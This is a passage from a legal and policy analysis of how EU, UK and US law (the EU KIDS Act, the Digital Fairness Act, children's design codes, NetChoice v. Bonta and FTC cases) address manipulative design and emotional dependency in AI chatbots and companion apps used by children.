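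In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) doubts that parents can carry this responsibility. YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents in June 2026. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. About 16% of this age group regularly used AI companions, although most such services exclude children under 13 in their terms. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with generative AI. Galissaire accepts there may be good reasons to treat social media and chatbots differently, but wants evidence to justify doing so.

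Parental controls are not mandatory now, and the survey shows that parents are poorly informed about what their children do. If a chatbot stayed locked until a parent enabled it, more parents would know that their children used it. They would still not know what happened in the conversations, and a parent who approves a homework helper may not realise that the child has started confiding in it. In the survey, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI confided in it.

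### Who would have to show that a chatbot is safe

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the EU KIDS Act was "reversing the burden of proof", so that platforms must show they are safe by design. As LaCasse describes the proposal in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, very large online platforms would have to submit compliance plans to the Commission and put new products and services through an independent audit, after which the Commission could order corrections. Investigations would have to finish within 90 days. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, and the platforms would pay a fee towards the cost of supervising them.

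A standalone companion app may not be a very large online platform, even if many of its users are minors. It would have to comply with Article 14, but the authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise it, and the audits that LaCasse describes might not apply. In that case the provider would assess its own product before release, and an outsider might review the assessment only after something had gone wrong. It would be odd for these companies to face the lightest burden of proof, since they depend most directly on keeping users attached.

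The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the decision to cover AI companions and general chatbots in one framework. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, says existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependency or harmful replies to users in crisis. It asks for protections that are clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice.

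Other critics object to the age checks and the number of overlapping laws. Agustín Reyna, who directs the European Consumer Organisation, said that children need better protection but that age verification raises serious privacy concerns. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, warned that records linking children to their parents would attract criminals, and that the proposal duplicates existing law. The complaint about duplication has some basis. Galissaire notes that a single design feature could fall under the DSA, the EU KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law, with different authorities in charge. Article 34(7) would require those authorities to coordinate.

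### What the Digital Fairness Act would change for consumers

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keep most of its substance and add nearly twenty new obligations. Article 10, its general ban on deceptive design, would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or in a way otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the provider of a standalone chatbot. It would also omit Article 25's exception for practices that consumer law already covers.

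How much of a conversation Article 10 would cover is less certain. If a companion app tells a user that it will be heartbroken when she cancels her subscription, the message is plainly meant to influence an economic decision, but it is less clear that the same message does so when she goes to bed. The draft mentions economic behaviour only after deceiving and manipulating, but it connects them with the word "otherwise", which could mean that all the banned conduct must affect economic behaviour. A court might count spending more time on a service as an economic decision, particularly if the company earns money from that time.

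A blacklist in an annex to the proposal would ban specific designs regardless of their effect. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), published two days before the Commission's proposal, mentions fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. These are features of fixed interfaces that an inspector can recognise on sight.

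The Commission could also extend the list itself through a delegated act, which only the legislature can do under the present directive. This might be useful for chatbots, whose manipulative features may be discovered only after release. If researchers found that companion chatbots commonly send pleading messages to users who try to leave, the Commission could consider adding that practice without waiting years for a new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute about this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council, and a new outright ban may count as essential.

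### Advertising, prices and games

Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit advertisements targeted through profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses categories of personal data that EU law specially protects, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The DSA already imposes similar rules on online platforms, and the proposal would extend them to other traders.

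According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option that the Commission preferred in its impact assessment went further than Article 12 and would have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally. Debt is not one of the specially protected categories of data, so a lender could use browsing behaviour to find adults in financial trouble and show them advertisements for expensive loans without breaching Article 12. A regulator would have to rely on the AI Act, with its threshold of significant harm, or on the general rules against unfair practices.

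Article 13 of the proposal, on personalised pricing, protects vulnerable adults as well as minors if the pricing relies on profiling and is reasonably likely to cause harm. A trader could therefore face a specific ban on charging an indebted customer more because of her profile, but no equivalent ban on using the same profile to choose which advertisements she sees.

The proposals would also bar influencers from directly urging minors to buy something or to pester their parents for it. Article 14 of the Digital Fairness Act would require traders to show the real-money price of items sold for virtual currency, such as the gems or coins that players buy in a game. In products aimed at minors or known to be used by them, traders would have to switch these currencies off for minors until a parent approves.

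The Commission chose to replace the directive with a regulation mainly because it wants to enforce some of the rules itself, which it can do only if they apply directly in every member state. For widespread infringements across the EU, it could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities handle a coordinated case, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned. Any breach of the new digital fairness obligations would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to show that the breach influenced consumers' decisions.

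### Are "addictive design" and "emotional dependency" clear enough to obey?

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties.

Under Article 9 of the EU KIDS Act, social media and video-sharing platforms could not design or run their services with the aim of making minors' use compulsive or excessive, or in a way that would probably have that effect. The article gives examples that companies can check their products against, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting, and features that make users return regularly or lose a benefit.

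The general test is harder to apply because "excessive" needs a standard of comparison. In the French survey, 92% of the teenagers who used generative AI said they spent more time than they would like on at least one of the tools. If regulators used that standard, hardly any product would pass. Galissaire warns against reading such answers as evidence of addiction, but thinks the differences between products deserve attention. Among companion users, 59% gave this answer about companions, compared with 45% for general-purpose tools. This comparison might help a regulator decide which products to examine first, but it would not establish how much use is excessive.

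Emotional dependency is even harder to define. Roeingh finds Article 14 unclear about when attachment becomes dependency and what counts as simulating a relationship. A child can return to the same chatbot, confide in it and find comfort without obvious harm. For Roeingh, the grey area begins when regular use becomes reliance, for example when the chatbot acts upset because the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The same design may also affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently.

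A chatbot can simulate friendship without calling itself a friend. Consistent empathy and agreement can be enough, and these often come from how developers train language models. Article 14 does not expressly address training. A small company that rents a model from a large laboratory would have to prevent a tendency produced by training it did not do, perhaps using only written instructions to the model and a filter on its replies.

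One argument for leaving the terms open is that consumer law has worked for decades with words such as "unfair", which authorities and courts gradually make more precise. An exhaustive list would also be easy to evade. If the law prohibited chatbots from telling children "I missed you", a provider could have its chatbot say "the day felt long" instead. And a company that closely studies what keeps its users coming back has weak grounds for claiming that it cannot tell whether they are becoming dependent.

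That last argument is persuasive for a large company with millions of conversation logs, but less so for a new one, because Article 14 requires an assessment before release, when there are no minors who have used the product for months. Fines of up to 6% of revenue are hard to justify where a careful provider could not have predicted the result. The legislature could reduce the problem by copying the structure of Article 9 and adding examples to the general test. Roeingh's signs of reliance would be reasonable examples, since a tester can look for most of them in a transcript, though slower effects would still require long-term monitoring.

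### Should a chatbot remember a child?

The rule on memory is more definite. A tester posing as a child can mention a dog's name one day and check whether the chatbot uses it the next. The dispute is about whether the rule would make children safer.

Recital 32 of the EU KIDS Act gives the Commission's reasons. Persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information about a child and reinforce harmful patterns over time. It also makes the relationship feel continuous, and a child may find it harder to stop talking to a system that seems to know her.

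But memory can also protect children. Roeingh gives the example of a child who discloses suicidal thoughts one evening. If the chatbot keeps no record of this, it may miss the significance of what the child says the next day. Article 14's safety exception sensibly allows for such cases, but it may be difficult to apply because nobody can know in advance which remarks will matter. One mention of a skipped meal means little, but five in two weeks may be a warning, and a provider can notice the pattern only if it has kept a record of each one. The more it keeps for safety, the more sensitive information it accumulates. A provider could also stretch the exception to cover almost everything a child says.

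One possible answer is to separate the two uses. A safety system could keep a short record of warning signs and make the chatbot more careful, while the chatbot would have no access to the child's stories and so could not use them to seem closer to the child. This would preserve most of the protection, but the system would hold information about the child that the chatbot did not reveal, which raises a question of honesty.

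The rule would also hinder ordinary uses. A chatbot that helps with mathematics is more useful if it remembers that a pupil struggles with fractions. The words "by default" suggest that somebody, perhaps a parent, could switch memory on. If this took a single tap, many families would probably do it for the sake of the homework, and if the same product also served as a companion, the companion would gain memory too. The rule's effect would also depend on what counts as a previous interaction. A companion app could present months of messages as one continuous conversation, and its provider might argue that none of them belonged to a previous interaction.

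### How far the proposals have got

Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve each proposal and can change its text. When the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog examined the Digital Fairness Act on 12 November, neither institution had taken a position on it. Organisations were still commenting on the EU KIDS Act in early December. Parliament's earlier call for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions suggests that some members will want stricter rules on access than the Commission proposed.

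The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the blog describes as short for a law that would make companies across the EU redesign their interfaces. The Commission would get its own enforcement powers only if legislators also adopt a third proposal, a new regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities. Until the new rules apply, a standalone companion app in the EU must comply with Article 5 of the AI Act, the existing consumer directive and data protection law, none of which mentions emotional dependence.

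## What do children's design codes require?

The EU KIDS Act would make companies assess a chatbot's risks before any child uses it. The United Kingdom already imposes a similar duty through its Age Appropriate Design Code, better known as the Children's Code, and several US states have borrowed from that code. A design code sets standards for any service that children are likely to use. To enforce it, a regulator checks whether the company met the standards and does not have to find a child whom the service harmed.

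The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the UK code after Parliament called for one in the Data Protection Act 2018. The code's standards are guidance. According to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*, their legal force comes from existing data protection law. To act against a company that ignores a standard, the ICO therefore has to show that the company broke that law, usually the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection regulation.

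The code covers online services that process personal data, even if their providers do not aim them at children. Unlike the Digital Services Act, which leaves out many chatbots, it can apply to a standalone companion app as easily as to a social network. However, the 2018 Act excludes preventive and counselling services, and the provider of a wellbeing chatbot might argue that its product is one.

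### The UK standards that bear on exploitation

The code, published as the ICO's *Age appropriate design*, has fifteen standards. The first requires companies to treat the best interests of the child as "a primary consideration" when they design a service, according to the guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. The word "a" leaves room for other considerations, including profit. But the ICO thinks a company's commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the draft code. The phrase "best interests of the child" is otherwise open to interpretation, and Collinson and Persson's *What Does The 'Best Interests of the Child' Mean* reviews the literature on it.

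The standard on detrimental use of data covers uses known to harm children's wellbeing. The draft mentioned marketing techniques and "sticky" features, which keep children on a service. Suppose a companion app worked out from a girl's messages that she was loneliest on Sunday evenings, and sent her a notification every Sunday at seven. The ICO could object to that use of her data without showing how it affected her in particular.

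The standard on nudges comes closest to the language of exploitation. The ICO's *Nudge techniques* advises companies not to "exploit unconscious psychological processes" to make children share more data or switch off privacy protections. One of its examples is the human need for affirmation, which chatbots satisfy very well. A chatbot that praised a ten-year-old for turning on location sharing would clearly breach this standard. The standard would probably not apply if the chatbot used the same praise to keep him talking past his bedtime, because when to go to bed is not a decision about privacy.

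Two other standards set defaults, which an inspector can check in minutes. Privacy settings must be high by default, and profiling must be off unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason to have it on. In the wording EdLaw reproduces, a company may profile children only if it protects them from harmful effects, in particular from "being fed content that is detrimental to their health or wellbeing".

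Finally, companies must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The UK GDPR already requires one before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people, and it prescribes the contents:

- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why;
- an assessment of whether that is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
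- the measures the company will take against those risks.

If a high risk would remain despite these measures, the company must consult the ICO before it starts. The ICO interprets "rights and freedoms" to include human rights in general as well as privacy, so an assessment can cover loneliness or manipulation.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved part of the code's approach into the UK GDPR. Online services that children are likely to use must now take account of "children's higher protection matters" when deciding how to protect personal data. One of these, Mondaq reports, is that children's needs differ by age and stage of development. The ICO has since revised its guidance on children's data to point to the relevant standards of the code. The Act gives the ICO a firmer legal basis for asking whether a service suits children of a particular age, but it does not specifically ban exploiting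 them.

### Snap's My AI

The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) sets out its best-known use of these rules against a chatbot, My AI, which Snap built into Snapchat using OpenAI's models. Snap began to consider a generative AI feature in January 2023, released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February, and gave it to every Snapchat user in the UK on 19 April. Users aged 13 to 17 made up about 35% of the chatbot's daily users while only subscribers had it, and about 13% of its UK users in April. A Snap document from that month described the product as an "AI best friend".

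ICO staff met Snap the day after the wider release and later asked for the impact assessment. Snap called it a "live document" and was reluctant to share it, so in May the ICO formally demanded it. Snap eventually handed over four versions, the earliest dated three days before the launch.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, in which it provisionally found fault with all four required parts of the assessment. Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations to select advertisements, or how long it kept different kinds of data. It had not considered how generative AI might change what users disclosed. It had not assessed the risks of advertising to teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of teenagers not understanding what happened to their data. In the first two versions of the assessment, Snap stated that the general risks would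 be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but proposed no measures specific to them. Most risk ratings were single words with no reasoning.

Snap had also changed the notice that users saw when they first opened My AI, removing a warning against sharing sensitive information. It gave no reason for this in the assessments, although there was evidence that users were sharing such information.

The notice also provisionally found that Snap had launched without consulting the ICO, even though all four versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high". Snap replied that the rating was a recording error, and a senior executive signed a witness statement saying that the real conclusion had been "medium". The ICO remarked on how such an important error could be repeated four times in a supposedly rigorous process, but accepted the explanation.

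Under the threatened sanction, Snap would have had to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO approved a new assessment. When the ICO announced the notice in *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), it cautioned that nobody should yet conclude that Snap had broken the law.

Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November, almost nine months after the launch. It listed seven risks, among them that teenagers might rely too much on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. It also went through all fifteen standards of the code. Snap's measures for teenagers included:

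- treating each user as the younger of their stated age and the age Snap inferred;
- rewriting the opening notice so that teenagers could follow it, and advising them to ask an adult if unsure about an answer;
- letting parents see whether their child used My AI, and later switch it off;
- making the chatbot less useful for writing homework.

On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth assessment complied with the law and closed the case without an enforcement notice. Its provisional view of the first four assessments never became a final finding.

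The ICO judged only the quality of Snap's risk assessment and made no findings about the rest of its processing. It expressly declined to endorse some of Snap's conclusions, such as the claim that people are likely to be "more tentative" with My AI than with older query-based services. The decision reports no test of how My AI talked to a lonely fourteen-year-old. The investigation did get Snap to write down the risk of emotional reliance and give parents a way to turn the chatbot off, which is more than the AI Act's ban has visibly achieved so far. But Snap was supposed to complete the assessment before launch, and teenagers used the chatbot for most of a year without an adequate one.

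### What the US codes prohibit

California's legislature unanimously passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, drawing on the UK code. The Act protects everyone under 18 and covers businesses whose online services children are likely to use. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a ruling on the Act by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, quotes the two provisions most relevant to exploitation.

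The first forbids a business from using a child's personal information in a way it knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to a child's physical health, mental health or "well-being". The second prohibits using dark patterns to lead children to hand over unnecessary personal information, give up privacy protections, or "take any action" that the business knows, or has reason to know, would be materially detrimental to them. The words "any action" make this much broader than the UK standard on nudges. They could apply to a purchase, or to another hour with a chatbot. Penalties run up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

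Maryland's Kids Code, in force since October 2024, has the same penalties but defines its main term. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *NetChoice v. Brown*, a company acts in the "best interests of children" if its design or use of data does not do two things. It must not benefit the company "to the detriment of children", and it must not result in one of four kinds of harm:

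- reasonably foreseeable and material physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm;
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy;
- discrimination.

This is unusually close to the philosophers' idea of exploitation, in which someone gains from another person's weakness. But the wording could forbid each of the two things separately, or only a practice that does both. On the second reading, a company whose chatbot severely distressed children could defend itself by showing that it gained nothing from their distress.

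The two states also define dark patterns differently. California's definition covers interfaces that have "the substantial effect" of impairing a user's choice, while Maryland's covers those designed or manipulated with that "purpose". A chatbot that learned in training to plead with children who try to leave would fit California's definition more easily, if a court accepted that a conversation is a user interface.

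Vermont's code takes effect at the start of 2027. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that it imposes a duty of care based on how a service's design and use of data affect minors. The state's attorney general has proposed two rules to implement the code, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, commented on them in October. Nebraska also has a code, and New Jersey enacted one in August 2026. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* notes that the Vermont and Nebraska codes avoid California's phrases about material detriment and best interests. This difference in wording has become important because of what happened to California's Act in court.

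### NetChoice v. Bonta

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2022, before the Act took effect. It argued mainly that the Act violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The courts have not yet reached a final judgment. Their rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case continues.

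In September 2023 the district court blocked the entire Act. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld part of that order in August 2024. It agreed that California probably could not require impact assessments, because the state would be regulating companies' speech by making them give opinions on whether material on their services might harm children, and then mitigate the risk. Impact assessments, the ICO's main tool against Snap, are therefore probably unconstitutional in the form California required. Maryland still requires them, and a court there has yet to rule on them.

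The Ninth Circuit sent most of the other questions back to the lower court. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than its application to one company. In 2024 the US Supreme Court had held that such a challenger must address all of a law's applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

NetChoice made a new argument about which businesses the Act covers. Under the Act, features known to interest children, such as cartoons, games or celebrities, are one sign that children are likely to use a service. NetChoice argued that a business must examine its own content to apply this test, so the Act regulates speech based on its content and must pass the strictest constitutional scrutiny. The district court agreed and blocked the whole Act again in March 2025.

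California replied that the definition identifies businesses regardless of what they publish. Children may also use taxi apps, ticket sellers and payment services. On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit found this argument persuasive. Any one of six indicators is enough to bring a business under the Act, and some require only audience figures, which many companies already have. NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content and had not shown how the law would affect other businesses.

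The Ninth Circuit also lifted the block on the age estimation requirement. NetChoice argued that the requirement would force companies to decide which content suits which age, and the district court had assumed that companies would need to collect private information to comply. The Ninth Circuit emphasised that companies can skip age estimation if they give every user the protections meant for children, and it noted California's evidence that some methods need no extra data. It asked the district court to reconsider the issue with a fuller record.

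NetChoice had more success arguing that the provisions on data use and dark patterns are too vague. A law must give people a fair chance to understand what it forbids, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when speech is involved. California said "materially detrimental" plainly means meaningful harm to a child's body, mind or general well-being, and gave the example of using a child's data to recommend tobacco. The judges regarded such examples as extreme. Companies need to know whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings count, and the Act offers no guidance. Because the Act refers to harm to "a child", a service with millions of young users might also be liable if even one of them reacted badly.

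California argued that "best interests" should mean what it means in custody disputes. But a family court studies one child's circumstances, while a company would have to decide in advance what is good for every child who might open its app. The state also argued that a company would not break the law if it had no reason to know of any harm. The court answered that this does not help a company that cannot tell which harms it is supposed to know about.

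The drafting point about a single child seems right to me, and a legislature could fix the problem by referring to children of a given age as a group. The objection to broad terms is less convincing. British companies have worked with "best interests" since 2020. They have detailed guidance on each standard, and the regulator gave Snap months to correct its assessment. California offered companies no comparable guidance, and its Act allowed a separate penalty for every affected child.

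### Which provisions stand

The appeal ruling took effect on 3 April 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *April 3 Update* (2026), businesses in California must now:

- estimate the ages of child users, or protect all users as if they were children;
- set privacy defaults to a high level;
- write privacy information and terms in language suited to the children likely to read them;
- give a child an obvious signal when a parent or anyone else is monitoring or tracking them;
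- enforce their own published terms and policies;
- collect precise location data only where strictly necessary.

The duty to enforce published terms could matter for AI companions, since the terms of most of them exclude children under 13. The impact assessments, four restrictions on data use and the ban on dark patterns remain blocked. The phrase "best interests of children" still appears in the provision on default settings, in an exception that lets a company choose a lower setting. NetChoice had not challenged that provision individually.

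Both sides presented the ruling as a success. By NetChoice's count, five of the six substantive provisions it challenged are still blocked. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief in support of California, emphasises in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has twice lifted most of the district court's order. On exploitation specifically, NetChoice has the better claim, because the blocked provisions are the ones that deal with it most directly.

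California has since passed AB 2246, which was signed on 10 September 2026 and replaces the 2022 Act from 1 January 2027, according to Orrick's *Age Appropriate Design Code Act*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the bill as repeating parts of the old Act without the provisions that courts had found unconstitutional. The drafters tried to solve the vagueness problem by listing specific harms and aiming the ban on dark patterns at tricking children out of personal information, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The same analysis gives penalties of $5,000 and $15,000 per child, double the old amounts. A mid-year version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, also let children cancel contract terms that they or their parents had accepted because of a design feature.

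Other states' codes face similar suits. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, expects the vagueness ruling to lead to new challenges, because other codes use the same terms. EPIC thinks NetChoice cannot easily use the ruling against states that left those terms out. Both may be right about different states. Maryland uses "best interests" but defines it by particular harms, so its code is a good test of whether a definition is enough to overcome a vagueness challenge. The federal court there refused to dismiss NetChoice's suit in November 2025 and left the code in effect. MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026) reports that in July the judge let NetChoice add a claim that the code burdens trade between states, again without deciding whether the code is constitutional. In Vermont,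 NetChoice sued in November 2026, arguing in part that the code does not clearly define the age checks it requires.

### What a code catches and a ban misses

A companion app might store a thirteen-year-old's messages by default and use them to build a profile of her moods. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have to link that profile to distorted behaviour and then to significant harm. Under the UK code, the ICO could start with the default setting and the lack of a justification for it. It could do so in the first week, before there was any harm to measure, and could still act if each child later lost only a little sleep. A code is also clearer for a careful company, since "switch profiling off" is easier to follow than "do not materially distort behaviour".

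Children's design codes do not protect vulnerable adults, such as a widower who buys a second warranty or a borrower in debt. The UK code also applies only when personal data is processed, so it may not cover an offline toy that dares a child to climb a bookcase. The AI Act's ban covers that toy whether or not it processes personal data. A company can also complete every section of an impact assessment and still release a chatbot that exploits children. The ban prohibits the exploitation itself and carries heavier penalties.

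Both kinds of law are difficult to apply to conversation. The codes' precise standards cover settings, location data and privacy choices, and a company can meet them without changing what its chatbot says. A regulator needs a broad standard, such as "best interests" or "well-being", to act against a chatbot that tells a child it will be sad if she leaves. The UK still uses those terms and supports them with guidance, but the Ninth Circuit found them too vague to enforce against companies in California.

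## When does the US Federal Trade Commission act against manipulative design?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act has forbidden "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. These terms are at least as vague as those the Ninth Circuit rejected in California's code, and Congress left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts to work out what they cover. The law applies to almost every kind of business, including standalone companion apps, which can fall outside the EU's Digital Services Act. Section 5 does not mention vulnerable people, but their vulnerability becomes relevant under the FTC's tests for deception and unfairness.

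### Deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct towards it. The FTC does not have to show that the practice fooled anyone. It does not need separate proof of harm either, because it treats injury and materiality as the same thing. In its view, people who would have chosen differently without the deception have suffered an injury.

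The word "reasonably" rules out eccentric misunderstandings. A baker who sells Danish pastry made in America is not liable to the few customers who believe it came from Denmark. But when a company targets a particular audience, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that audience, and it gives children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples. A dying patient who believes an exaggerated claim about a cure may be acting reasonably, even if a healthy person would not believe it. In a 1964 case against the manufacturer Ideal Toy, the FTC adopted the finding that false advertising to children tends to "exploit unfairly a consumer group unqualified by age or experience" to suspect exaggeration.

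A chatbot designed for children might tell a nine-year-old that it will cry if she leaves. An adult would probably take this as a figure of speech, but a reasonable nine-year-old might believe it and stay. Staying is arguably conduct towards a product, so the FTC might not have to show that the message influenced a purchase.

The test is less helpful to a confused 80-year-old man who uses an assistant sold to the general public, because the company did not target older people. The FTC could argue that a chatbot targets each user because it writes each message for one person. In an old case about land sales, the FTC judged salesmen's statements by how the people they were talking to would understand them. It does not appear to have made this argument in a case about a chatbot.

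### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness requires an injury to consumers that meets three conditions:

- it is substantial;
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided it;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994.

Vulnerability matters mainly to the second condition. The FTC normally expects consumers to protect themselves by comparing products and avoiding bad ones. It acts when a seller creates or "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". One of its examples is a company whose workmen dismantled people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought something. Another is "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer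 patients.

That last phrase is the nearest American equivalent of the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but it has no closed list of traits. The lonely woman of forty, whom the EU ban leaves out, could belong to a highly susceptible class. However, the FTC concedes in a footnote that undue influence is hard to define, and says it will act only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

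The same footnote shows that vulnerability can also affect the remedy. In the case about cancer patients, the FTC banned the advertisements instead of requiring fuller disclosure, partly because the patients were so susceptible.

According to another footnote, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", which makes the American test wider than the European one. The FTC could therefore add up the four euros that the shopping assistant took from each of a million pensioners.

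### Purchases by children

Between 2014 and 2017 the FTC pursued Apple, Google and Amazon over games in their app stores that sold virtual items to children for real money. Many of the games were free to download. After a parent entered a password in Apple's store, the child could keep buying for fifteen minutes without it, and according to the FTC, Apple did not tell parents this. Google's store allowed thirty minutes. Amazon at first required no password, and an internal company message compared the situation to a house on fire.

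The FTC argued that the charges were unfair because the account holders had not authorised them. Apple settled in January 2014 for at least $32.5 million in refunds, and Google settled that September for at least $19 million. Both had to obtain express, informed consent before billing for in-app purchases. Amazon fought the case and lost in April 2016. The judge held that customers had no reason to expect charges in an app labelled as free. More than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds, but the court refused to issue an injunction against similar conduct in future.

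In all three cases, the injured person was the parent, who lost money. The children were likely to run up charges because they had trouble resisting a game or understanding that its coins cost real dollars, but the FTC did not have to prove that anyone had manipulated a child.

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed in December 2022 to pay $520 million in two settlements. One provided $245 million in refunds over dark patterns. The FTC alleged that confusing and inconsistent button layouts led players to buy things by accident, for instance while waking the game from sleep mode, and that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The settlement required Epic to stop locking accounts over disputed charges and to obtain affirmative consent before charging anyone.

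The second settlement imposed a $275 million penalty over children's data and also resolved an unfairness claim that is more relevant to chatbots. Epic had switched on live voice and text chat by default and matched children and teenagers with strangers, some of whom bullied, threatened or harassed them. The FTC treated this as substantial injury although nobody lost money through it. Epic had to turn chat off by default for minors. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the harm counted as substantial injury.

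In January 2025 the FTC reached a $20 million settlement with Cognosphere, the company behind Genshin Impact. Players buy loot boxes, which contain random prizes, through several layers of virtual currency. According to the FTC, the company misled players about their chances of winning rare prizes, obscured what those prizes cost, and unfairly marketed loot boxes to children and teenagers. Cognosphere had to stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent, disclose the odds and exchange rates, and let players buy the boxes directly with real money.

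In 1934, in *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, the US Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a company that sold children penny sweets, a few of which had a coin hidden inside. The Court objected that the company exploited children who could not protect themselves, and it did not require that anyone had lied to them.

### The subscription and children's privacy laws

Under Section 5 alone, the FTC normally cannot seek civil penalties until a company has broken an order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also held that the provision the FTC had been using to seek refunds directly in federal court allows only injunctions. The agency therefore looks for narrower statutes that carry penalties, and two of them apply to many products that vulnerable people use.

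The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, covers online subscriptions and other arrangements in which a company treats silence as consent to further charges. A seller must disclose the important terms before it takes billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

ROSCA was central to the FTC's largest dark pattern case. The agency sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made cancelling needlessly difficult. Amazon staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before it disclosed the terms. Amazon settled days later, during the trial, for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also had to provide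 a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as signing up.

The law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (August 25, 2026)* describes two smaller cases in which the FTC also used ROSCA. A bill payment company agreed to pay $2.1 million over undisclosed fees and misleading claims about its links to billing companies. The FTC also sued a credit repair business for falsely promising to improve people's credit scores and failing to disclose recurring charges properly, and a court froze its assets the next day. People who pay for credit repair are often in financial trouble, but ROSCA does not require the FTC to prove that they were vulnerable. Likewise, if a companion app hides its price or its cancel button, the FTC does not have to prove that a subscriber was lonely.

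The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires operators of online services to notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to services directed at children, and to other services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. According to a fact sheet by ChangeLab Solutions, the Act originated partly in an FTC letter about KidsCom, a children's website that passed off product information as independent appraisal. The FTC was worried about manipulative marketing as well as data, but the Act regulates only children's data.

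On 21 August 2026 the Department of Justice, acting on a referral from the FTC, announced a settlement with TikTok over allegations that it collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. The complaint also alleged breaches of the FTC Act and the company's 2019 consent order. TikTok agreed to pay $300 million, plus another $100 million once a court lifts an earlier order against its predecessor, according to the Wiley newsletter. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* places this among the largest recoveries ever under COPPA.

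COPPA controls whether a chatbot company may collect what a ten-year-old types. Once a parent has agreed, the Act barely regulates how the chatbot talks to the child. It does not protect fourteen-year-olds at all.

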